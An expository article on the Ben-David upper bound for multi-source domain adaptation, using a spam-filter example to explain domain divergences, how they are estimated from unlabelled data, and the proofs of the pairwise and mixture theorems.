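# The Ben-David bound for multi-source domain adaptation: when training on several shifted sources helps a target

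## What it means to learn from several sources for one target

Multi-source domain adaptation means training a classifier on labelled data from several domains, the sources, so that it works on another domain, the target, for which only unlabelled data exist. The Ben-David bound is an upper limit on the classifier's error on the target. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) built it from the amount of labelled data, a distance between the domains that can be estimated from unlabelled data, and the lowest error that one classifier can reach on all the domains together. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2026) call the choice of what to transfer from the sources to the target a central problem.

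A spam filter is the usual example. An email provider has mail from several users who marked each message as spam or legitimate, and a new user arrives with a full inbox of unmarked messages. *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples* (Bickel and Scheffer, 2006) describes this problem. Each user receives messages from their own unknown distribution, and the unlabelled inbox is the only evidence of it. The labelled messages come from public sources that represent most inboxes poorly.

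Suppose three existing users have marked messages for the filter. The first has the same kind of job as the new user but has marked only 500, the second is an accountant who has marked 1,500, and the third runs an online shop and has marked 8,000. A filter trained on the first user's mail alone will pick up chance patterns. Adding the shop owner's mail dilutes those patterns, but it also teaches the filter that supplier offers are legitimate, and the new user may regard them as spam. *Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) describes the same trade-off for a system that predicts which websites each of many users will find interesting, where pooling users enlarges the sample but makes it less like the user in question. Adding another user's mail helps when the benefit of a larger sample outweighs the harm of a less similar one. Because the new user has marked nothing,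 the provider cannot choose between the two filters by counting their mistakes on that user's mail.

### Domains, classifiers and errors

A domain is a pair ⟨D, f⟩, where D is a probability distribution over inputs, here messages, and f is a labelling function. For each input x, f(x) is the probability that its label is 1 (spam). For most messages f(x) is 0 or 1, but it falls between them for messages the user labels inconsistently. Each user is one domain. The N users with marked mail are the sources, ⟨D₁, f₁⟩ to ⟨D_N, f_N⟩, and the new user is the target, ⟨D_T, f_T⟩.

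A classifier, or hypothesis, h gives every input the label 0 or 1. The learner picks h from a hypothesis class H, for instance all filters that add up a weight for each word and flag the message when the total passes a limit. The error of h on source j is

εⱼ(h) = E |h(x) − fⱼ(x)|, with x drawn from Dⱼ,

which is the probability that h gives a wrong label to a random message of user j. The target error ε_T(h) has the same definition with D_T and f_T. The empirical error ε̂ⱼ(h) is the fraction of user j's marked messages that h gets wrong, and the learner can compute it.

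Let m be the number of labelled examples in total and βⱼ the share that comes from source j. In the example m is 10,000 and the sample shares are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. Ben-David and colleagues study learners that choose source weights α₁ to α_N, non-negative and summing to one, and then pick the classifier with the lowest weighted empirical error:

ε̂_α(h) = α₁ε̂₁(h) + α₂ε̂₂(h) + … + α_N ε̂_N(h).

Each message from source j then counts αⱼ/(βⱼm) in training. If the weights equal the sample shares, every message counts the same, as in ordinary training on the pooled mail, and the shop owner's messages dominate. If each of the three users gets a weight of one third, a message from the first user counts as much as sixteen from the shop owner. A weight of zero discards a user's mail. A user's mail therefore helps if some positive weight on that user leads to a classifier with a lower target error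 than a weight of zero does.

### The guarantee for a single distribution

In ordinary learning theory, the training and test data come from one domain. Even then, a low training error can be luck, and this is more likely when the set of classifiers H can fit the data in more ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. H shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling, some classifier in H produces it. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

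Some filters use only one number, the share of suspicious words in a message, and flag every message whose share is at least b. The learner chooses only the threshold b. Any single message can be flagged or passed, depending on b. With two messages, the filters can produce only three of the four labellings, because no b flags the message with the lower share and passes the one with the higher share. Their VC dimension d is therefore 1. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 4*, adds that d rises to 2 if the learner may also reverse the rule and flag messages below the threshold, and that linear thresholds on k features have a VC dimension of k + 1. A linear filter on 1,600 word counts thus has d = 1,601. The number of adjustable parameters often but not always equals d. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a class of rounded sine waves that has one parameter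 and an infinite VC dimension.

If H shatters a set of 2m points, the labels of m of them don't rule out any labelling of the other m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that, for every method that learns from m examples, there is a data distribution on which some classifier in H makes no mistakes, yet the method has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a classifier with an error of at least 1/8. But once n exceeds d + 1, where d is the VC dimension of H, the class can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible labellings when n is large.

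This count leads to the single-distribution guarantee. In the version that Crammer and colleagues use, n is the number of independent labelled examples (at least d/2) and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

|ε̂(h) − ε(h)| ≤ c, where c = √( 8 · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

It follows that the classifier ĥ with the lowest training error is nearly as good as the best classifier h* in the class:

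ε(ĥ) ≤ ε̂(ĥ) + c ≤ ε̂(h*) + c ≤ ε(h*) + 2c.

The first and third steps apply the guarantee, and the middle one holds because no classifier has a lower training error than ĥ.

With δ = 0.05, the guarantee gives one-number thresholds a margin c of about 0.11 for 10,000 messages and 0.013 for a million. For the linear filter on 1,600 word counts, the margin at 10,000 messages is 2.1, which is vacuous because no error exceeds 1. It falls to 0.1 only at about 14 million messages. The constants are loose, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, for the least favourable distribution, the number of examples needed for a fixed margin does grow in proportion to d. Any multi-domain bound built on this guarantee inherits its looseness, even when the domains are identical.

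### What fails when the domains differ

The chain of inequalities above has the same ε at both ends, so if the training mail comes from one user and the filter serves another, it bounds the error on the first user's mail and contains no term for the second user's. Crammer and colleagues' version of the guarantee requires the examples to be independent but allows them to come from different distributions. The training error on pooled mail therefore still converges as the sample grows, but to the average error over the sources. A million more messages from the shop owner would give a precise estimate of that average but would not bring it closer to the target error.

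When the source and target differ, training error may also fail to show that a class of classifiers H cannot fit the labelling rule. In ordinary learning, if no classifier in H can fit the rule, every one of them has a high training error given enough data. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues pointed out that this no longer holds across domains, because one can construct a labelling rule that some classifier in H matches on the source but every classifier in H misses badly on the target.

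The threshold filters show how a source-trained classifier can fail without warning. Suppose a source user and the target user agree on how to label every message. Messages with a share of suspicious words between 0.3 and 0.7 are spam, and those above 0.7 are legitimate security bulletins that quote spam. If the source user receives no bulletins, a filter with threshold 0.3 makes no errors on that user's data. If bulletins make up 90 per cent of the target user's mail, the same filter has a target error of 0.9.

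In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues said they believed that their constructed cases do not occur in realistic problems when H is rich enough. They built this belief into their theory by assuming that some single classifier does well on both domains. The sum of that classifier's errors on the two domains, called the joint error λ, appears in their bound and its successors.

### Other inputs or other labels

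The bulletin example is a case of covariate shift, in which inputs occur with different frequencies in the target but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. In the notation above, D changes and f does not. Alternatively, f can change, so that the same input gets a different label. For example, one user may want a shop's newsletter that another considers spam, even if their inboxes hold identical messages.

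Unlabelled mail helps with only one of these. Comparing unlabelled messages from two inboxes can show the provider that one is full of bulletins, but not that their owners disagree about newsletters. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which every source label is reversed in the target. The source data then contain all the information about the target's labelling rule, but a classifier that learns the source well does terribly on the target.

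The two kinds of change often occur together. Blitzer and colleagues also give the example of predicting gender from height with training data that contain more women than men. Suppose men make up a quarter of the training data and half of the target population. Heights typical of men are then more common in the target, so the inputs change. The labels also change, because at a height equally common among men and women, the probability that the person is a man is 0.25 in training and 0.5 in the target. The learned boundary between the two groups is therefore wrong for the target, and giving the men more weight in training corrects it.

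Theories of adaptation differ in which changes they allow. Work on covariate shift assumes that the labelling rule is the same everywhere. For classification, Crammer and colleagues instead assume that all sources share one input distribution, that only the labelling functions vary, and that the learner knows an upper limit on how far each source's labels depart from the target's. The 2010 bound allows both changes at once. As a result, it cannot guarantee a low target error and only relates that error to the joint error, which is large when no classifier in H suits both the sources and the target.

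### What the learner has and lacks

The learner has labelled examples from each source and unlabelled examples from the sources and the target, all drawn independently from their distributions. It can compute the empirical error of any classifier on any source and estimate how far the target's inputs lie from the sources' inputs. Without target labels, it cannot estimate the target error or the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2010 that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate the joint error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored the joint error in their own experiments on product reviews because they judged that one good classifier of positive and negative wording probably exists for all products, which the unlabelled reviews could not have confirmed.

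The theory also covers the easier case where the new user has marked a few messages. The target then becomes one of the N sources, with a small share of the samples and perfect relevance.

### How the bound came about

*Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) introduced the distance between distributions on which the bound is based. The distance can be estimated from finite samples, and it was designed to detect changes in the process behind a stream of measurements, such as the strength of metal beams leaving a factory. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues used it in a bound for one source and one target with a common labelling rule. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman meanwhile studied many sources with the same inputs but different labels, first in a conference paper and then in a full version in 2008. Blitzer and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2007 and proved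 the first multi-source theorem that allows different inputs, different labels and any choice of source weights. They also corrected an inequality in the 2006 proof, which had used the wrong version of the distance. Their theorem compares the target with the weighted mixture of all sources. The full 2010 paper restates it and adds a second theorem that compares the target with each source separately.

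## Measuring the distance between domains from unlabelled data

To compare two inboxes without labels, the provider first has to decide what counts as a difference between them. The most familiar measure is the total variation distance, also called the L1 distance. It compares the probability of every possible set B of messages under the two distributions and doubles the largest gap:

d₁(D, D′) = 2 · sup_B |Pr_D[B] − Pr_D′[B]|.

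The distance d₁ is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no messages in common. Ben-David and colleagues use it to show that any classifier's target error is at most the sum of its source error, the distance d₁ between source and target, and the average difference between the two users' labelling functions. They then give two reasons to look for another distance.

The first problem is that nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If the inputs are continuous, two samples share no points. The set of points in the first sample then contains all of that sample and none of the second, so the measured distance is 2 even if both samples come from the same distribution. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, note that a large but finite set of possible inputs also makes estimation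 infeasible. Checking whether inputs with n yes-or-no features follow a uniform distribution takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, which is about 10²⁴⁰ for 1,600 features.

The second reason is that d₁ includes differences that don't affect any classifier in H. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5, but are 0.2 apart. Suppose the share of suspicious words in an email is uniform between 0 and 1 in one inbox, and the other inbox is the same except that it has no shares whose ninth decimal is 5. Such shares have probability 0.1 in the first inbox and 0 in the second, and d₁ is twice this difference, or 0.2. Yet any threshold filter flags the same fraction of both inboxes to within a billionth.

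### Regions that classifiers can mark out

Both problems go away if B ranges only over regions that classifiers in H can mark out. Let I(h) be the set of messages that h flags. The H-divergence is

d_H(D, D′) = 2 · sup_{h in H} |Pr_D[I(h)] − Pr_D′[I(h)]|.

It never exceeds d₁, and it equals d₁ if H contains every possible classifier. The HΔH-divergence has the same form, but its regions are those where two classifiers in H disagree:

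d_HΔH(D, D′) = 2 · sup_{h, h′ in H} |Pr_D[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_D′[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

Threshold filters show the difference between the two. Suppose we sort a source user's and the new user's messages into five bands by their share of suspicious words, and each user's messages are spread evenly within each band.

| Share of suspicious words | Source user | New user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | 10% | −10 |
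| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | 10% | −10 |

A filter with threshold b flags everything from b upwards. The largest gap between the shares of mail flagged for the two users is 10 percentage points, for instance at b = 0.2, where the filter flags 80 per cent of the source user's mail and 90 per cent of the new user's. The H-divergence is twice this gap, or 0.2. For thresholds on a line, the largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the difference between two samples, and Kifer and colleagues present their distance as a generalisation of it.

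Two filters with thresholds b and b′ disagree on the messages between b and b′, so the disagreement regions are intervals. The interval from 0.2 to 0.4 has the largest gap between the two users' shares of mail, 20 points, and the HΔH-divergence is twice that gap, 0.4. The total variation distance is larger because it can also use sets that are not the disagreement region of any pair of threshold filters. One such set combines the second and fourth bands, which hold 70 per cent of the new user's mail and 40 per cent of the source user's. Doubling this 30-point gap gives a total variation distance of 0.6.

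### Why disagreement regions matter for errors

A classifier makes an error wherever it disagrees with the labelling rule, so bounding how much its error can rise from source to target requires comparing the probabilities of disagreement regions in the two domains. Suppose both users regard every message with a share of at least 0.2 as spam, and the provider uses a filter with threshold 0.4. The filter is wrong on the second band, so its error is 0.2 for the source user and 0.4 for the new user. This rise of 0.2 equals half the HΔH-divergence. Half the H-divergence is only 0.1, so it does not bound the rise.

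For other classes, the H-divergence can be 0 even though the domains differ. Take two filters, one that flags messages with a link and one that flags messages with an attachment. In the source inbox, half the messages have both and half have neither. In the target inbox, half have only a link and half have only an attachment. Each filter flags half the messages in each inbox, so the H-divergence for this class of two is 0. But the filters agree on every source message and disagree on every target message, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, the maximum. If both users count a message as spam exactly when it has a link, the attachment filter has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The 2006 proof applied the H-divergence to a disagreement region without accounting for cases like this.

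The learner doesn't know the labelling rule, so it cannot tell which disagreement region matters. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, give this as the reason for taking the largest gap over all pairs of classifiers. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source message, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability on the target. It follows from the definition that, for every pair in H,

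|ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T).

If both users share a labelling rule that belongs to H, h′ can be that rule, and the inequality directly limits the change in error. Otherwise, the proof of the bound takes h′ to be a classifier that does well on both domains, which adds the joint error λ to the bound.

### How much unlabelled data the estimate takes

Let U and U′ be samples of m′ unlabelled messages each, drawn independently from D and D′. The empirical divergence d̂_H(U, U′) uses the fraction of each sample that a classifier flags instead of the probability. Ben-David and colleagues adapt a result of Kifer and colleagues to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

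d_H(D, D′) ≤ d̂_H(U, U′) + 4 · √( (d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ),

where d is the VC dimension of H. As in the single-distribution guarantee, this works because H can label a sample in only a limited number of ways.

For threshold filters, with d = 1, m′ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.15. For the HΔH-divergence, Ben-David and colleagues replace d by 2d, which raises the margin to 0.19. At the same sample size, the linear filter on 1,600 word counts, with d = 1,601, has a margin of 5.0 for the H-divergence, which is useless because that distance cannot exceed 2. With a million messages from each inbox, the margin falls to 0.61. Unlabelled messages are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones, but a worst-case guarantee can require a very large number of them.

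Bun and colleagues study half the H-divergence, which they call the "fooling distance", and show that estimating it to within ε generally takes on the order of d/ε² samples. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of the class, so the rate does not depend on the number of possible inputs. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues left open whether an error margin that adapts to the data could be tighter. Mansour and colleagues had already proved one that replaces the VC dimension with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample at hand. Bun and colleagues show that this quantity also sets a lower limit on the number of examples needed. For testing a sample against a known distribution, their method needs at most roughly the square of the number of examples that any method must use.

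A small sample can make two inboxes look further apart than they are. If 800 messages from each inbox give 1,600 linearly independent word-count vectors, some linear classifier separates the two groups perfectly, and the empirical H-divergence is 2 even if both groups come from the same user.

### Reading the distance off a classifier

Computing d̂_H means searching H for the region with the largest gap, and this is the same task as training a classifier to tell the two inboxes apart. Give every source message the label 0 and every target message the label 1. A classifier h that predicts "target" for the messages in I(h) makes two kinds of mistake. On the source its error rate is the fraction of source messages in I(h), and on the target it is the fraction of target messages outside I(h). If e is the average of these two rates, then

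(fraction of target messages in I(h)) − (fraction of source messages in I(h)) = 1 − 2e.

The classifier with the lowest average error e has the largest gap, so d̂_H is 2(1 − 2e), where e is that lowest error. This assumes that H also contains the reverse of each of its classifiers, so that the direction of the gap doesn't matter. The distance is 0 when e is 50 per cent, which is chance level, 1 when e is 25 per cent, and 2 when the classifier separates the domains perfectly.

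In the table above, the best threshold for telling the two users apart is 0.2. It wrongly assigns 80 per cent of the source user's messages to the new user and 10 per cent of the new user's messages to the source user. The average error is 0.45, so the distance is again 2(1 − 2 × 0.45) = 0.2.

When the samples differ in size, e must still be the average of the two error rates, not the overall share of mistakes. With 8,000 source messages and 800 target messages, a classifier that labels everything "source" is wrong on only 9 per cent of messages. But its error rates on the two samples are 0 and 100 per cent, so e is 50 per cent and the distance is correctly 0.

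In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues used this method to compare half a million words of financial news from the *Wall Street Journal* with half a million words from abstracts of biomedical papers. They used about three million yes-or-no features describing a word and its context. A linear classifier gave an estimate of 1.796, which corresponds to an average error of about 5 per cent. When they replaced the features with 200 random combinations of them, the estimate fell to 0.223, an error of about 44 per cent. The texts were the same, so the distance depends on the features and the class of classifiers as well as on the domains. Adversarial training methods use this by learning features that prevent such a classifier from telling the domains apart. Experiments are needed to determine whether the estimates predict target error.

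### Why the usual estimate is too low

The formula requires the best classifier in H, but training usually doesn't find it. For linear classifiers, even approximating the lowest possible error is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for all data sets unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. The resulting classifier's error e is at least as high as the best classifier's, so 2(1 − 2e) is at most d̂_H.

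There is a second shortfall. If H contains a filter that flags nothing, every region I(h) is also a disagreement region, namely between h and that filter. Hence

estimate ≤ d̂_H ≤ d̂_HΔH.

A valid guarantee requires an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence, but the usual estimate is a lower bound. In the table, if training settled on a threshold of 0.6, the classifier would assign 40 per cent of each user's messages to the new user. Its average error would be 50 per cent, which gives an estimate of 0, although the HΔH-divergence is 0.4.

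So a high estimate is better evidence than a low one. If a classifier separates two inboxes well on unseen messages, the inboxes differ in a way that H can express. If it fails, the inboxes may be similar or the training may have gone badly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged in both papers that their estimate does not give a valid upper bound, and used it as a guide.

A better algorithm cannot solve this in general. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that for linear classifiers it is NP-hard even to tell whether the HΔH-divergence between two finite sets of points is close to 0 or close to 2. They start from a set of points with positive and negative labels and compare the positive points with the negative ones:

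- If some linear classifier gets nearly all the labels right, it disagrees with a constant classifier on nearly all of one group and almost none of the other. The divergence is then close to 2.
- If the divergence is not small, some pair of linear classifiers disagrees much more often on one group than on the other. Multiplying the two classifiers gives a quadratic classifier that predicts the labels better than chance.

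An efficient test for the divergence would therefore distinguish data that a linear classifier fits almost perfectly from data on which every quadratic classifier is close to chance. Earlier work had shown that making this distinction is NP-hard. That result concerns the worst case, and the divergence is easy to compute for some classes. For thresholds on a line, Kifer and colleagues compute the largest gap over intervals exactly. They sort the two samples together, keep a running difference between the fractions of each sample seen so far, and subtract its lowest value from its highest.

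### Discrepancy

The distances so far suit classifiers that are either right or wrong. For other tasks, such as predicting how many minutes a user will spend on a message, the size of a mistake matters. Mansour and colleagues generalise the HΔH-divergence to any loss function L. Their discrepancy between two distributions is

disc_L(D, D′) = max_{h, h′ in H} |E_D[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_D′[L(h(x), h′(x))]|.

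For classification, L is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. The averages are then probabilities of disagreement, and the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence because the discrepancy's definition leaves out the factor 2. The discrepancy in the table is 0.2. Mansour and colleagues trace the underlying distance back beyond Kifer and colleagues, to a 1996 work by Devroye and co-authors.

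The choice of loss can greatly change which differences between domains the distance detects. For example, if predictions are linear in one feature x and the loss is the squared difference, the difference between two predictions has the form ax + c, and the average of its square depends only on the averages of x and x². Two distributions with the same mean and variance therefore have a discrepancy of 0, however different their shapes.

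A more recent version takes the classifier h that the learner has already trained and compares it with every other classifier f in the class:

disc_h(D_S, D_T) = sup_f ( Pr_{D_T}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_{D_S}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ).

It can be much smaller than the discrepancy over all pairs, because it leaves out disagreements between classifiers that the learner will never use. In the table, a filter with threshold 0.6 has a value of 0.1, half the discrepancy. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that the number of unlabelled examples needed for the estimate again depends on the VC dimension, but that computing discrepancies can be intractable even for simple classes.

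Chandrasekaran and colleagues found efficient tests for this version by making assumptions about the source inputs and, in some cases, comparing h only with similar classifiers. One test is for classifiers that combine several linear conditions, with source inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution. In this setting, two classifiers that rarely disagree on the source can differ only near the trained classifier's boundary or far from the centre of the data, so the test counts the target inputs in those places. If there are few, it certifies that the discrepancy is small, whatever the target distribution. Otherwise, it rejects and gives no guarantee.

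### Rényi divergence

Another family of measures compares two distributions input by input and ignores H. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, use the Rényi divergence of the target from a source. For an order r > 0 other than 1, and with D(x) for the probability of input x, it is

R_r(D_T ‖ D_S) = 1/(r − 1) · log₂ Σₓ D_T(x) · (D_T(x) / D_S(x))^(r−1).

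As r approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For r = 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio D_T(x)/D_S(x) over target inputs, and as r goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the table, the average ratio is 1.4 and the largest is 2, in the second band.

These ratios multiply the source error, whereas the HΔH-divergence adds to it. If source and target have the same labelling rule, the target error is at most the largest ratio times the source error. A filter with a source error of 0.01 then has an error of at most 0.02 for the new user in the table. Adding half the HΔH-divergence instead gives a limit of 0.21, even when the joint error is 0. The result of Mansour and colleagues, with the average ratio, gives a limit of √(1.4 × 0.01), or about 0.12.

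The Rényi divergence also depends on direction. Suppose half of a source user's mail is of kinds the new user never receives, and the other half has the same distribution as the new user's mail. The largest ratio of target to source density is 2, so the error at most doubles from the source user to the new user. The HΔH-divergence can be as high as 1 here, which would add 0.5 to the bound.

The Rényi divergence works poorly when the new user receives mail that the source user doesn't. If even 1 per cent of the target's messages have probability 0 in the source, the divergence is infinite for every order of 1 or more, and the limit on the error is vacuous. But if the other 99 per cent follow the source distribution, the HΔH-divergence is at most 0.02. Ben-David and colleagues point out that, in general, inputs found in only one domain raise the HΔH-divergence substantially only if they coincide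 with regions where classifiers disagree.

Ben-David and colleagues list the Kullback–Leibler divergence alongside d₁ as a measure that nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Mansour and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner receives each source's distribution, or an approximation to it, and not just a sample of messages.

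## The proof of the multi-source bound

The HΔH-divergence limits how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change from one inbox to another. The provider cares about errors, which are disagreements between a classifier and a user's labels, and those labels may not match any classifier in H. The proof gets from disagreements to errors with the triangle inequality, which Crammer and colleagues also use for their multi-source bound. For one input distribution, write ε(f, g) for the average of |f(x) − g(x)|. Any three labelling functions then satisfy

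ε(f, g) ≤ ε(f, k) + ε(k, g),

because the same inequality holds for every single message. If two filters disagree on 5 per cent of a user's messages and one of them is wrong on 10 per cent, the other is wrong on at most 15 per cent.

### One source and one target

Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source and target error. This sum is the joint error, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). Ben-David and colleagues prove that every classifier h in H satisfies

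ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The proof takes three steps:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)
2. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)
3. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T).

Line 1 is the triangle inequality on the target, with h* as the intermediate function between h and the new user's labels. Line 2 replaces the disagreement between h and h* on the target with their disagreement on the source, which differs by at most half the HΔH-divergence. This step requires h* to belong to H, because the divergence covers only pairs of classifiers in H. Line 3 is the triangle inequality on the source, with the source user's labels as the intermediate function. The errors of h* on the source and the target add up to λ.

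The two sides can be equal. In the five-band example from the previous section, the error of the filter with threshold 0.4 rises by exactly half the distance, and λ is 0 because the filter with threshold 0.2 makes no errors. So no factor below ½ would work in general.

If the two inboxes have the same inputs but opposite labels, every classifier's errors on them sum to 1, so λ is 1 and the inequality is vacuous.

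But λ can also be large when the users agree on every label. In the earlier example, security bulletins make up 90 per cent of the new user's mail, and any threshold filter that flags the spam also flags the bulletins. Suppose half of the source user's mail is spam, and so is half of the new user's remaining mail. A filter with threshold 0.3 has an error of 0 for the source user and 0.9 for the new user. A filter that flags nothing has errors of 0.5 and 0.05, and no threshold has a lower sum, so λ is 0.55. If H included a filter that flags only the band from 0.3 to 0.7, where the spam lies, λ would be 0. The joint error therefore depends on H and both input distributions, as well as on any disagreement between the users.

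Exchanging the roles of source and target in the proof gives the same limit in the other direction, so

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The multi-source proofs use this two-sided form.

When the learner estimates the distance from unlabelled messages, Ben-David and colleagues add the whole error margin from the previous section to the limit. Half would be enough, because the distance enters the limit with a factor of ½. For threshold filters and 10,000 messages from each inbox, they add 0.19 when 0.10 would do.

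Going through h* also makes the inequality loose when the domains are identical. If the best filter is wrong on 5 per cent of messages, λ is 10 per cent, and the limit on that filter's target error is 15 per cent. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, compare this with a bound by Mansour and colleagues that keeps the disagreement between h and the best source classifier instead of splitting it into two errors. When one classifier h* is best on both domains, that bound is

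ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T).

The bound of Mansour and colleagues never exceeds the 2010 bound in this case, and gives exactly 5 per cent in the example. When the best source classifier and the best target classifier differ, it also includes the disagreement between the two classifiers on the source. This disagreement can be large even if a third classifier does almost as well as the best one on each domain, and then the 2010 bound can be smaller.

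### How fast the weighted training error converges

With several sources, the learner minimises the weighted training error ε̂_α(h), so the proof must bound the gap between ε̂_α(h) and the true weighted error ε_α(h). A labelled message from source j contributes (αⱼ/βⱼ) · |h(x) − fⱼ(x)|, which lies between 0 and αⱼ/βⱼ, and ε̂_α(h) is the average of all m contributions. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of m independent quantities with limited ranges differs from its expected value by t or more. The bound is 2 exp(−2m²t²/R), where R is the sum of the squared ranges.

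Source j supplies βⱼm messages, each with a squared range of (αⱼ/βⱼ)². Adding these up over the sources gives R = mW, where

W = α₁²/β₁ + α₂²/β₂ + … + α_N²/β_N.

For a fixed classifier h, this yields Lemma 6 of Ben-David and colleagues:

Pr[ |ε̂_α(h) − ε_α(h)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²/W).

The factor W is at least 1, because W − 1 equals the sum of (αⱼ − βⱼ)²/βⱼ over the sources. It equals 1 only if each source's weight αⱼ equals its share βⱼ of the sample, so that every message counts the same. Any other weighting makes the training error less reliable, as if the learner had only m/W messages.

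The three users from the spam example supply 500, 1,500 and 8,000 marked messages. The last column gives the margin t that the training error of one fixed filter exceeds with at most 5 per cent probability.

| Source weights | W | m/W | Margin t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 (sample shares) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| One third each | 3.1 | 3,224 | 0.024 |
| 1, 0, 0 (first user only) | 20 | 500 | 0.061 |

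The learner picks its classifier after seeing the messages, so the margin must hold for all classifiers in H at once. The standard argument imagines a second sample with the same number of messages from each source. If some classifier's training error is far from its true error, its errors on the two samples probably differ as well. On the 2m messages of both samples together, H can produce at most (2m + 1)^d labellings, where d is its VC dimension. Adding up the failure probabilities over these labellings gives a margin for the whole class. In the appendix of the 2010 paper it is

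c_α = 2 √W · √( (2d ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H then has a weighted training error within c_α of its true weighted error. For threshold filters and δ = 0.05, c_α is 0.10 with the sample shares as weights, 0.17 with equal weights and 0.44 with the first user's messages alone.

### From the sources to the target

The proof still has to bound the gap between the weighted source error ε_α(h) and the target error ε_T(h). Two ways of doing this lead to two theorems.

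One way is to compare each source with the target separately. Let λⱼ be the joint error of source j and the target. The weighted source error is an average over the sources, so its gap from the target error is at most the average of the individual gaps. Applying the two-sided inequality to each source gives

|ε_α(h) − ε_T(h)| ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ ( λⱼ + ½ d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T) ).

The other way is to treat the weighted sources as a single source. Let D_α be the distribution that picks source j with probability αⱼ and then draws a message from it. The mixture joint error is

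γ_α = min over h in H of { ε_T(h) + Σⱼ αⱼ εⱼ(h) }.

The one-source argument, with D_α as the source, gives

|ε_α(h) − ε_T(h)| ≤ γ_α + ½ d_HΔH(D_α, D_T).

Write G for the right-hand side of either inequality, ĥ for the classifier in H with the lowest weighted training error, and h*_T for the classifier in H with the lowest target error. The rest of the proof is the same for both:

1. ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_α(ĥ) + G
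2. ≤ ε̂_α(ĥ) + c_α + G
3. ≤ ε̂_α(h*_T) + c_α + G
4. ≤ ε_α(h*_T) + 2c_α + G
5. ≤ ε_T(h*_T) + 2c_α + 2G.

Lines 1 and 5 use the gap between the sources and the target, and lines 2 and 4 use the convergence of the training error. Line 3 holds because ĥ has the lowest weighted training error. This is the single-distribution argument from the first section, with an extra step at the start to go from target error to source error and another at the end to go back.

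Writing out 2c_α and 2G gives the two theorems. Both hold for source weights chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled messages.

**Theorem 4 (pairwise).**

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h*_T) + 4 √W · √( (2d ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ)) / m ) + Σⱼ αⱼ ( 2λⱼ + d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T) ).

**Theorem 5 (mixture).**

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h*_T) + 4 √W · √( (2d ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ)) / m ) + 2γ_α + d_HΔH(D_α, D_T).

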